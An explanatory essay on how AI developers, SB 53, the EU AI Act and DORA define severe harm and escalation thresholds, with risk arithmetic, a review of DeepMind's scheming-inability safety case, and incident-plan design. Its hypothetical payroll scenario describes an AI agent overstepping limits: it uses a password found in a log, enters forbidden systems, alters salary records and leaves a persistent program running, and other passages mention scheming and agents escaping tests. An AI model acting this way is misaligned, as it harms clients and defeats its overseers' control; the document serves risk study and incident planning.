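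The number of people affected is uncertain too. The life insurer Mirae Asset first put its leak at about 6,800 people, and inspectors raised the figure to 10,418, according to Segye Ilbo's *미래에셋생명 1만 418명·고팍스 2009명 개인신용정보 유출…초기 발표보다 2배 이상 급증*. The new figure passed 10,000, the threshold at which South Korean law requires a company to report a leak of credit information within 72 hours. The count for the crypto exchange Gopax rose from nine people to 2,009. Bithumb argued that 5,600 customer records should count separately because the attackers had taken them in an encrypted file, but the regulator included them all.

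Reports also conflict about what leaked. The Korea Times says the data did not include names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. Segye Ilbo lists all three among the leaked data but says there was no sign that account passwords were stolen. Segye Ilbo's account is more plausible because Shinhan disclosed that attackers had taken customers' names and 66 identification numbers.

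Grouping the breaches makes little difference to how severe they look as a privacy violation. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, a breach affecting between 1,000 and one million people is "substantial". Shinhan's leak of about 25,000 customers' data is at that level, and so would be all 40 breaches together, even if every record belonged to a different person.

By late October, Shinhan had not decided whether to compensate people for the leak itself. One option was to enrol them in insurance that would pay each person up to 10 million won if criminals stole their money. Payouts would total 250 billion won, or about $186 million, if all 25,000 people claimed the maximum. If nobody claimed, customers would have lost no money, but strangers would still know how much they earned and could borrow.

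## How the threshold changes a risk assessment

Before a company releases an AI model, its risk assessors have to imagine possible disasters and decide which deserve attention. A team that counts any loss above $1 billion as catastrophic has to consider a cyberattack that shuts a large port for two weeks, while a team with a $100 billion threshold can leave that attack out and concentrate on pandemics and attacks on national power grids.

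The teams would also test for different abilities. The first would check whether the model can break into one well-defended company, and the second whether it can break into hundreds. If both accepted a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, the second team would be accepting the same chance of a loss 100 times larger.

### What developers mean by "severe harm"

OpenAI has published two thresholds. The higher one is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. The framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

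OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, has the lower threshold. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" in the higher threshold means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, that threshold is about 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money. A cyberattack that killed 300 people and did $5 billion of damage would be well above the lower threshold but well below the higher one.

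OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer one in May, it said the older one remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The lower threshold closely follows SB 53, except that OpenAI's wording mentions only deaths, not serious injuries. OpenAI gives the numbers as examples of what its definition includes, so 51 serious injuries might still count.

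Google DeepMind has avoided setting a numerical threshold. In a 2025 paper on AI safety, its researchers described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They excluded a fatal self-driving car crash, included human extinction, and left society to decide on everything in between.

Developers also borrow from one another and from the law. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework when setting its criteria for which dangers to track. Anthropic has recommended California's definition to governments. However, a company can support one threshold in law and use another internally, as OpenAI does.

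OpenAI's definition may soon change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that in many cases dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a framework for documenting the safety of training runs was still in progress. The company listed no new version of the Preparedness Framework under *Safety* on its news page between October 7 and November 9.

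### From a severity level to a capability threshold

Nobody can test a model for "thousands of deaths". Testers can only find out what the model is able to do, so assessors have to work backwards from the harm to an ability. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Choose the harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries.
2. Describe a path to it. For example, terrorists with only basic technical training make a known pathogen or poison.
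3. Identify the ability that the path depends on. Here, the model must give such people meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. OpenAI calls this the "High" threshold.
4. Find tests that approximate the ability, since nobody can ethically ask novices to make a weapon.
5. Attach safeguards. A model that crosses the High threshold needs protection against theft during development and against misuse before release.

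A second threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, or that could make a biological weapon with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI associates this level with millions of deaths. If a model reaches this level, the company's rule requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

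The third step involves the most guesswork. The number of people who die in an attack depends on how many groups try, how competent they are and how quickly doctors respond, and none of these is a property of the model. A model that helps a novice make a known poison could contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000.

OpenAI's documents suggest that the severity level has little effect on where capability thresholds are set. The middle tier for biological weapons in the Frontier Governance Framework repeats the High threshold from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and the top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical one. OpenAI lowered its harm threshold by a factor of up to 200 but kept the same capability thresholds. Dangerous abilities may increase in such large steps that one capability threshold works for both amounts of harm, or OpenAI may simply have reused existing text.

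A model's abilities alone can trigger major decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold didn't require OpenAI to estimate how many people an attack might kill or how much it might cost. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had already paused many of its research workloads involving Astra until they met a stricter security standard.

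In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed thresholds even further removed from severity. AI companies would agree on thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity is much easier to measure than danger, but two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if only one had access to hacking tools.

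### Dangers that a definition leaves out

The definition has more influence over which dangers a company studies in the first place. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** assessors can identify a path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can follow the ability with evaluations.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the threshold.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused it in the same way, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools of 2021.
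- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Persuasion was also on the list until April 2025, when OpenAI said it would no longer test models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example to swing an election, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

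OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this explanation "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed out that the first version of the framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which covered a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. It is hard to believe that such a model couldn't contribute to thousands of deaths.

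A more ordinary case shows why OpenAI's criteria exclude much of this area. If a model's propaganda changed the result of a close election, perhaps nobody would die, economists would struggle to price the damage, and voters could choose differently four years later. The harm would be real, but it probably wouldn't meet the severity criterion and might not meet the last one either.

The Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation again because the EU's code of practice lists it as a systemic risk. So far the wider definition has had a limited effect on testing. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. It has set three capability tiers for each of the other systemic risks in the document but none for manipulation.

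A definition that includes political disorder covers more scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models six risks. Developers usually base their tests on three of them: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. A company that tested only for dangerous abilities might never examine the other three, which are a gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

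### What counts as acceptable

Once assessors know which harms count, someone has to decide how likely those harms can be before a company holds back a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A company that had fully quantified its tolerance would probably have scored higher.

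Even a company that adopted the best practices of all twelve companies would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest score among the study's four areas. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company with a low score may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests.

Risk assessments often use words such as "acceptable" instead of numbers. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and that it records why it considers the risk acceptable. It also takes the sensible precaution of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, but it doesn't say what probability would be too high. The online essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about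 the safeguards in that older document, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

A company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it names one. If it publishes a number, outsiders can argue with it and notice if the company later raises it, instead of having to infer the accepted risk from the company's safeguards. This scrutiny is possible even though, as developers can fairly reply, any number would be a guess. Nobody has the data to distinguish a one-in-1,000 chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from a one-in-10,000 chance, and a precise figure could give the public false confidence.

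Some companies measure the risk from their models against the risk from their competitors' models. This can justify releasing a model that adds little to the danger already present, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising without any company exceeding its own limit.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", which made it harder for outsiders to check the argument when they tried.

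The argument had two main parts. First, a scheming model would need situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and how people are watching it) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Second, tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety case never defined "severe harm". The reviewers concluded that nobody could review a claim of safety without knowing what the system was supposed to be safe from, so they wrote their own definition using two official sources.

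One was New York's RAISE Act, whose thresholds match those in SB 53. The other was a harm scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a government body that advises on physical and personnel security. The reviewers describe the scale's "severe" level as covering a single incident that causes 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or billions of pounds in economic impact.

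| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| Google DeepMind | No number | No number |
| UK NPSA, "severe" level | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds in economic impact |
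| Barrett and colleagues | More than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion in economic impact |

The UK scale's "severe" category ends at 1,000 deaths, roughly where OpenAI's higher threshold begins. The main text of the reviewers' paper gives a range of 100 to 1,000 deaths, which read literally would exclude an event that killed 5,000 people. The appendix omits the upper limit, which is surely what the reviewers intended.

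Once the reviewers had a definition, they could test the first part of the argument. It assumed that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and concluded that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers' counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage, which they say cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Nobody at CrowdStrike had hidden anything, and the faulty update had passed the company's normal checks. An AI system authorized to approve such updates might do as much damage without exceptional stealth.

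The outage disproves the premise if the threshold is $1 billion, but not if it is OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. The reviewers cite no accident close to that size. DeepMind could also reply that the outage didn't "significantly harm humanity". Because DeepMind didn't specify in its safety case how much harm that requires, readers can't tell whether the premise is false or just unproven.

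A risk assessment also depends on which losses count. New York's law counts property damage, while the reviewers count all economic losses. The outage, their best example, might not qualify under the law's narrower wording because much of its cost was lost business. They present their other example, Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million, as an especially clear case of severe harm, but it falls below their own threshold.

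Without a definition of "severe harm", it was also impossible to say how much evidence would be enough. Engineers demand stronger proof for an aircraft's flight controls than for its reading lights, because a failure of the controls could kill everyone on board. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on the stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the necessary stealth in real use. "Severe harm" could mean an expensive outage, for which weak support might be tolerable, or the end of civilisation, for which accepting weak support would be reckless.

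The review also has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, a common way to counter a developer's bias towards its own product. They had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They praised the argument for being unusually explicit and said its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They rated the strength of DeepMind's tests in words because they considered numerical ratings too subjective, which shows how hard it is to supply numbers.

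DeepMind's view that society should decide what counts as severe is reasonable in principle. But the company could have left that decision to society and still given readers a claim to check, by stating whether its argument held for losses of $1 billion, $100 billion and $10 trillion.

### The effect of a threshold 100 times higher

Raising a threshold from $1 billion to $100 billion reduces the number of events that qualify, but by how much? The answer depends on how quickly large losses become rarer as they grow. Researchers often describe extreme losses with a power law:

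P(L > x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here L is the loss from an event, x is the threshold, and P(L > x) is the probability that the loss exceeds it. The exponent α (alpha) controls how fast that probability falls as x rises, so huge losses are only somewhat rarer than large ones when α is low and far rarer when it is high.

If losses follow a power law with tail exponent α, making the threshold 100 times higher divides the expected number of events by 100^α. This divisor is 10 if α is 0.5, 100 if α is 1, and 1,000 if α is 1.5. An assessor who expected two events above $1 billion in a decade would therefore expect 0.2, 0.02 or 0.002 events above $100 billion.

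The same calculation works in reverse. If a forecast gives a 10% chance of at least one $100 billion event in five years, and events occur independently at a steady rate, the expected number of such events is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Multiplying by 100^α gives the expected number of events above $1 billion over the same period.

| α | Events above $1 billion for each one above $100 billion | Events above $1 billion in five years, given the 10% forecast | Chance of at least one |
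|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | About 1 | 65% |
| 1 | 100 | About 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | About 100 | Almost certain |

These values of α are assumptions, because there have been far too few enormous AI losses to estimate α. Small errors matter, since raising α from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the factor from about 63 to about 158. α probably also differs between dangers, since a virus can keep spreading after its release, while a bank can usually stop a faulty payment system. Real losses may not follow a power law at all, and they can't grow forever, because the world's population and wealth are finite.

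Even so, an assessor can use the calculation to check an alarming forecast against experience. If α is 1, a 10% chance of a $100 billion event in five years implies about two events above $1 billion every year. The chance of a year without one would be only 12%, and the chance of two such years in a row would be 1.5%. After two such years, an assessor should doubt either the forecast or the value of α. If α is 0.5, each year has an 81% chance of passing without an event above $1 billion, so two such years would be only weak evidence against the forecast. The check is weaker if the danger is growing, because most of the events could come near the end of the five years.

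The value of α also affects whether a high threshold makes sense. Among events costing between $1 billion and $10 trillion, those above $100 billion account for 91% of expected losses if α is 0.5, so a company that concentrates on them is dealing with most of the problem. If α is 1, they account for half. If α is 1.5, they account for only 9%, and the company would be overlooking most of the expected damage. OpenAI justifies its high threshold by saying that the worst risks deserve attention in proportion to their size, and this reason is therefore much stronger if α is low.

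A developer could make a dangerous model look acceptable by choosing a higher threshold. Imagine a company that tolerates a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in 10,000. Without safeguards, its new model has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing a loss above $1 billion. If the company sets its threshold at $1 billion, its safeguards must prevent 99% of those losses. If it instead sets the threshold at $100 billion and assumes that α is 1, the chance of a catastrophe is already one in 10,000, so the company can release the model without safeguards.

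### Comparing forecasts

Two forecasters can also appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose one gives a 10% chance of a $100 billion AI event in the next five years, and another gives a 65% chance of a $1 billion event. If α is 0.5, their forecasts match, even though the second sounds far more worried. If α is 1, the first is much more worried, because a 10% chance of a $100 billion event would make a $1 billion event almost certain.

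Published forecasts are even harder to compare, because they often differ in more than their monetary threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's question runs to 2050 and counts any event that kills enough people, whatever its financial cost. The MIT-led panel looked only as far as 2030 and included several kinds of harm that have no price. A power law for financial losses can't convert one forecast into the other, because it doesn't cover deaths or harm to privacy or democracy.

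Forecasts would be easier to compare if forecasters answered the same question at several thresholds. For example, a 50% chance of a $1 billion event and a 10% chance of a $100 billion event over the same five years would imply an α of about 0.4. A reader who thought huge losses were much rarer than that could see where they disagreed with the forecaster, and an assessor with a threshold of $10 billion could estimate a probability between the two.

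## How the definition works in an incident plan

In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a "catastrophic AI event" (reprinted in Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut people off from banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

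In a more cautious statement, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company runs exercises on a range of scenarios "to help us prepare for a variety of circumstances" but doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Most of the planning that Axios described is political, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions "a runaway AI wreaking havoc". The executives expect the public to revolt and Democrats in Congress to try to restrict AI quickly, so they are concentrating on educating members of Congress. Axios didn't report who at each company would decide to switch off a model, or whom that person would call first. The companies may well have plans that cover this, but the Axios report isn't evidence of them.

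Axios also did not report how much harm the executives would call catastrophic. Its example of the damage one person can do was the campaign against South Korean financial companies, in which the reported thefts were well below SB 53's threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called this "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

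NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* describes scenarios that include agents escaping from a company's own test and a criminal misusing a model that is already available. These would need different responses, because a developer can shut down its own test but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Acting before anyone knows the harm

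Most definitions of catastrophe depend on the final harm, but responders have to act before they know how large it will be. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. If its staff had needed a reliable estimate of the loss before disconnecting the trading system, they would have disconnected it much later.

An incident plan therefore needs escalation triggers, which are observable facts that move an incident to a higher level of response. Similarly, smoke sets off a detector long before anyone knows whether the fire will destroy a chair or the whole building.

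How sensitive a trigger should be depends on how much harm the response can do. Pausing one AI agent for ten minutes does almost no harm, so a weak sign of trouble is enough. Disconnecting a bank from its customers can do serious harm if the alarm is false, so that step needs stronger evidence. A plan with one threshold has to apply the same standard of evidence to both decisions.

### Ten incidents and eight questions

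Gomez, Harré and colleagues tested whether escalation triggers would catch real AI incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). They were interested in incidents that need an international response. From 27 possible factors in AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, they built a framework of eight questions:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude the subject, as they often do with military uses?
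3. Has a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone stolen a model's weights, or has the developer lost control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

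The answers determine whether to escalate the incident, send an alert about it, or discard it. A yes to the third question is enough to escalate, even if no harm has been confirmed.

Gomez and colleagues then tested the framework on ten incidents, asking whether it would have escalated each one, at which question, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed. Five incidents would have led to escalation, including a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure. Two would have led to alerts, including one in which security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database with 1.5 million login tokens for a platform used by AI agents.

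The framework excluded the other three, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved in that plot. The authorities had already disrupted it, but the same rule could be harmful in other cases. Investigators may need months to establish what a suspect learned from a chatbot, so a framework that requires evidence of causation first can delay the response to an attack still under way.

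Two of the escalations seem to depend more on judgement than on the written rules. In one, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The other concerned psychological harm to chatbot users. Escalating an incident because of its severity requires at least level 4 on a five-level scale. Gomez and colleagues report that both incidents escalated for this reason, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining those scores.

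Ten incidents are too few to show how often a trigger fails, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. The test is more useful for finding gaps in the rules, and Gomez and colleagues found four.

### Where existing triggers fail

Many triggers require confirmed harm, which the developer may never see. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, its developer has a record of the conversation but may never learn whether the user made it. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. Similarly, World Health Organization rules require countries to report smallpox however few people are ill.

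In the text of SB 53 published by AGORA, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues also include property damage, but that appears only in the version of the definition that protects whistleblowers. A developer might therefore not have to report a theft even if the thieves used the model to take $50 million from bank accounts.

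Assessing incidents one at a time can miss harm that adds up. At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and a reviewer who looked at one image would have seen a minor or moderate incident. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining several.

Other triggers use legal terms that engineers can't measure. The EU's AI Act counts a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. Before an engineer could build an alarm for this, someone would have to list the relevant duties, decide what would breach each one, and find data that would show it. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but they would not cover a data breach that caused documented psychological harm to some of its 10,000 victims.

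Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has said that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A plan that requires a distinct event would never trigger a response to this, but treating it as an emergency would mean responding indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses exceed a set level.

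That approach also helps establish causation. Any group of 700 million people includes many with serious mental illness, so the figure of 500,000 doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. A sudden rise a week after the release of a new model would be much stronger evidence that the model was causing harm.

### A comparison with the EU's rules for finance

Gomez and colleagues offer the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) as a better model. DORA covers technology failures at financial companies, which can usually tell from their own records whether a failure meets the act's thresholds.

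| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Death or serious harm to health | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured for a catastrophic risk, or one death or injury for some other incidents | More than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients |
| Money | Serious harm to property, with no amount | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | More than €100,000 |
| Duration | No number | No number | More than 24 hours |
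| Geographic spread | No threshold for an ordinary serious incident | No threshold | Two or more EU countries |
| Related incidents | No working method for finding a pattern | No rule for combining them | Companies must combine incidents with the same root cause |

SB 53's money threshold is several thousand times higher than DORA's, but the two serve different purposes. A large bank could lose €100,000, DORA's threshold, in a few minutes, so a plan that woke its chief executive for every such loss would do so too often. DORA's threshold makes more sense as one of several signs that a supervisor should know about a failure.

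DORA is also easier to apply because a bank knows who its customers are and when its payment system stopped working. An AI developer often doesn't know what its customers' customers did with a model's answer, so it would lack the data to apply DORA's numbers if an AI law copied them.

### What starts the reporting deadlines

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act give companies between 24 hours and 15 days to report, depending on the event.

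| Who must report | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer, SB 53 | It discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| Frontier developer, SB 53 | It learns that a critical safety incident puts someone at imminent risk of being killed or seriously injured | 24 hours |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system, AI Act | A serious incident | Usually 15 days |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system, AI Act | A widespread infringement | 2 days |
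| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, AI Act | A serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, AI Act | A breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Under SB 53, 15-day reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and 24-hour warnings go to whichever law enforcement or public safety agency is appropriate. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026), a law firm's alert, first says the 24-hour deadline applies when an incident "involves death or serious bodily injury", but later gives the correct test, an imminent risk of either. A company that copied the first description into its plan could wait for an injury before sending the warning.

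The 24-hour rule also has a gap. It applies only to a critical safety incident, and a loss of control counts as one only if it has already caused death or bodily injury. Suppose a frontier model escapes into a hospital's network and starts changing drug pump settings, but a nurse notices before any patient is hurt. Unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes, the developer might not have to warn anyone within 24 hours, however imminent the danger, though it would be reckless to rely on this reading.

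"Discovering" is a vague starting point too. An engineer may notice odd behaviour in May, a manager may recognise it as a security problem in early July, and the company's lawyers may conclude two weeks later that it meets the legal definition. SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. The safest plan is to record the time of the first alert and treat that as the start.

A developer doesn't need to know the final harm before it reports an incident. Under the version of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. If the developer learns more later, it may file an amended report.

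### A plan for a company that runs AI agents

Suppose the invented payroll company with $150 million in equity has 4,000 client businesses and uses AI agents to correct failed salary payments. SB 53's deadlines don't apply to it because it has never trained a frontier model. It should still tell the developer of the model it uses about an incident, because the developer can't report one it hasn't heard about. The company could also report the incident itself, since the Cal OES portal accepts reports from the public.

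Its plan might have four levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems the agent has reached | Only those it may use | An internal system it may not use | One outside organisation's system, without permission | Systems at two or more outside organisations, without permission |
| Clients affected | Up to 5 | Up to 40 | Up to 400 | More than 400 |
| Time since the first alert without staff stopping the harm | Under 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | More than 2 hours |
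| Highest plausible loss | Up to $150,000 | Up to $1.5 million | Up to $15 million | More than $15 million |
| Who decides | Engineer on duty | Head of security | Chief operating officer | Chief executive |
| What that person may order | Pause one agent | Pause all agents and cancel their passwords | Stop all salary payments | Shut down the company's network |
| Whom the company tells | Nobody outside | Affected clients and the model's developer | Also its banks, insurer and regulators | Also the police and the national cybersecurity agency |

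The money thresholds are 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the company's equity, so a larger company would have higher ones. The top threshold for clients is 10% of all clients, the same share that DORA uses for users. These numbers are starting points, and the company should change them after a few exercises.

The table also needs some rules about how to use it:

- One trigger is enough. If an agent has entered two clients' systems, the incident is at level 4 even if nobody has lost any money.
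- If staff can't measure a trigger within 30 minutes, they assume it is one level higher than their best guess.
- A death or serious injury puts the incident at level 4, whatever the company can afford.
- A low loss estimate never cancels a higher level set by another trigger.
- Anyone on duty may pause an agent without asking permission.

Each decision-maker also needs a deputy, because agents don't wait for people to return from holiday.

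### One night under the plan

Suppose the company has to pay 200,000 salaries averaging $2,500, or $500 million in total, at 6:00 on a Friday morning. The night before, an agent discovers that a failed payment goes through if it replaces the employee's account number with somebody else's. It finds an administrator's password in an old log file and starts changing 4,000 records an hour.

| Time | What staff know | Level | What they do |
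|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | Nothing. The agent has just started changing records. | None | Nothing |
| 1:20 a.m. | The agent has used an administrator's password to enter the employee database. | 2 | The engineer on duty pauses it and calls the head of security, who pauses all the other agents, cancels the password and calls the model's developer. |
| 1:50 a.m. | Records are still changing. The agent left a small program running on a server, already logged in. | 3 | The chief operating officer stops the 6:00 a.m. payments and calls the banks, the insurer and the regulators. |
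| 2:40 a.m. | Two clients report that someone has used the company's connection to open files in their staff systems. | 4 | The chief executive shuts down the network and calls the police and the national cybersecurity agency. |
| 2:45 a.m. | The changes have stopped. | 4 | Staff start restoring the records from a backup. |
| 9:00 a.m. | The finance team has its first estimate. The program changed 7,000 records, worth $17.5 million in salaries. | 4 | The company tells affected clients what happened and when their staff will be paid. |
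| Noon | The 7,000 employees work for 310 clients. | 4 | Staff check the restored records with those clients. |
| 3:00 p.m. | The restored records are correct. | 4 | The company pays all 200,000 people, nine hours late. |

The decision at 1:50 a.m. was the most important and the least certain. The chief operating officer knew that something was changing records, but not which records or how many. Suppose the company owes its clients $5 for every late salary, so stopping the payments would cost $1 million even if the alarm was false, while letting bad payments go out would cost $50 million. Stopping them then makes sense whenever the chance that they are bad is above 2%, and by 1:50 the chance was much higher.

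Repairs cost another $1 million, bringing the company's total loss to about $2 million. That is only a level 3 loss, and it is small because the staff responded before they knew how large it could become. A board member who looked only at the final figure might think the chief executive had overreacted. Final harm is therefore a poor basis for judging an incident plan, as well as for deciding how to respond during an incident.

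### The same night with a $1 billion threshold

If the plan's only trigger were a loss of more than $1 billion, the engineer on duty would probably still pause the first agent. But the plan wouldn't require anyone to wake the chief operating officer, and the program on the server would keep running.

By 6:00 a.m. it would have changed 20,000 records, and the company would send $50 million to the wrong people. Banks might recover some of the money, but many recipients would have spent it or would argue about giving it back. The company could lose up to a third of its equity in an incident that reached only 5% of the plan's threshold.

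The plan would have failed even in the worst case. If every salary that morning had gone to the wrong account, the company would have misdirected $500 million. That is only half the plan's threshold for an emergency but more than three times the company's equity, so the company would have been bankrupt long before its losses reached the threshold.

A bank that moves $10 billion a day could at least reach the threshold, but only after the first billion was gone. Lowering the threshold would help, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem. A plan with a single $15 million trigger would have covered the payroll company's incident, but the finance team's first estimate arrived at 9:00 a.m., three hours after the payments were due to leave.

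A loss of $1 billion can still be a reasonable threshold for a law. SB 53 uses it to define which risks frontier developers must plan for, and a state government doesn't need to hear about every payroll error. But copying a legal threshold into an incident plan is a mistake, because staff must be able to apply the plan during an incident, even at two in the morning.

### How plans fail

The most basic way for a plan to fail is to depend on facts that staff on duty can't find out in time. The payroll company's staff didn't know until noon how many clients were affected. If the client count had been the only trigger, the incident would have reached level 3 ten hours too late and never reached level 4. The company can check for this problem by sending staff a false alert as an exercise and timing how long they take to answer each question. If counting the affected clients takes ten hours, the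 plan needs a sign that staff can check faster, such as the number of records changed.

The people who need a fact sometimes work for another organisation. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see the danger first and have the least reason to report it, while the people who could judge the harm don't know what caused it. One of their ten incidents was a network of more than 280 websites that planted Russian propaganda to get it into AI training data. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors found the network. Even perfect data sharing between AI developers would not have uncovered it. In the payroll example, clients noticed the break-ins before the company did, so the plan needs a phone number that clients can call at night.

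Too many alarms are as dangerous as too few. Suppose the company's security software blocks an average of 25 unauthorised login attempts by agents each week, nearly all of them harmless. If each one woke the head of security, she would soon turn off her phone. The company could instead log the blocked attempts and wake her only if there were 40 or more in a week. If the attempts are independent, that many would occur by chance only about once in five or six years, so such a week would probably mean something had changed. Attempts that succeed should still trigger an immediate alarm.

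A normal level is only useful as a baseline if it is acceptable. If agents had leaked a few clients' records every week since the company installed them, an alarm based on changes would not go off. Gomez and colleagues would therefore combine alarms for sudden rises with fixed limits for particular kinds of harm. They also warn that if developers measure harm in different ways, each will in effect choose its own baseline.

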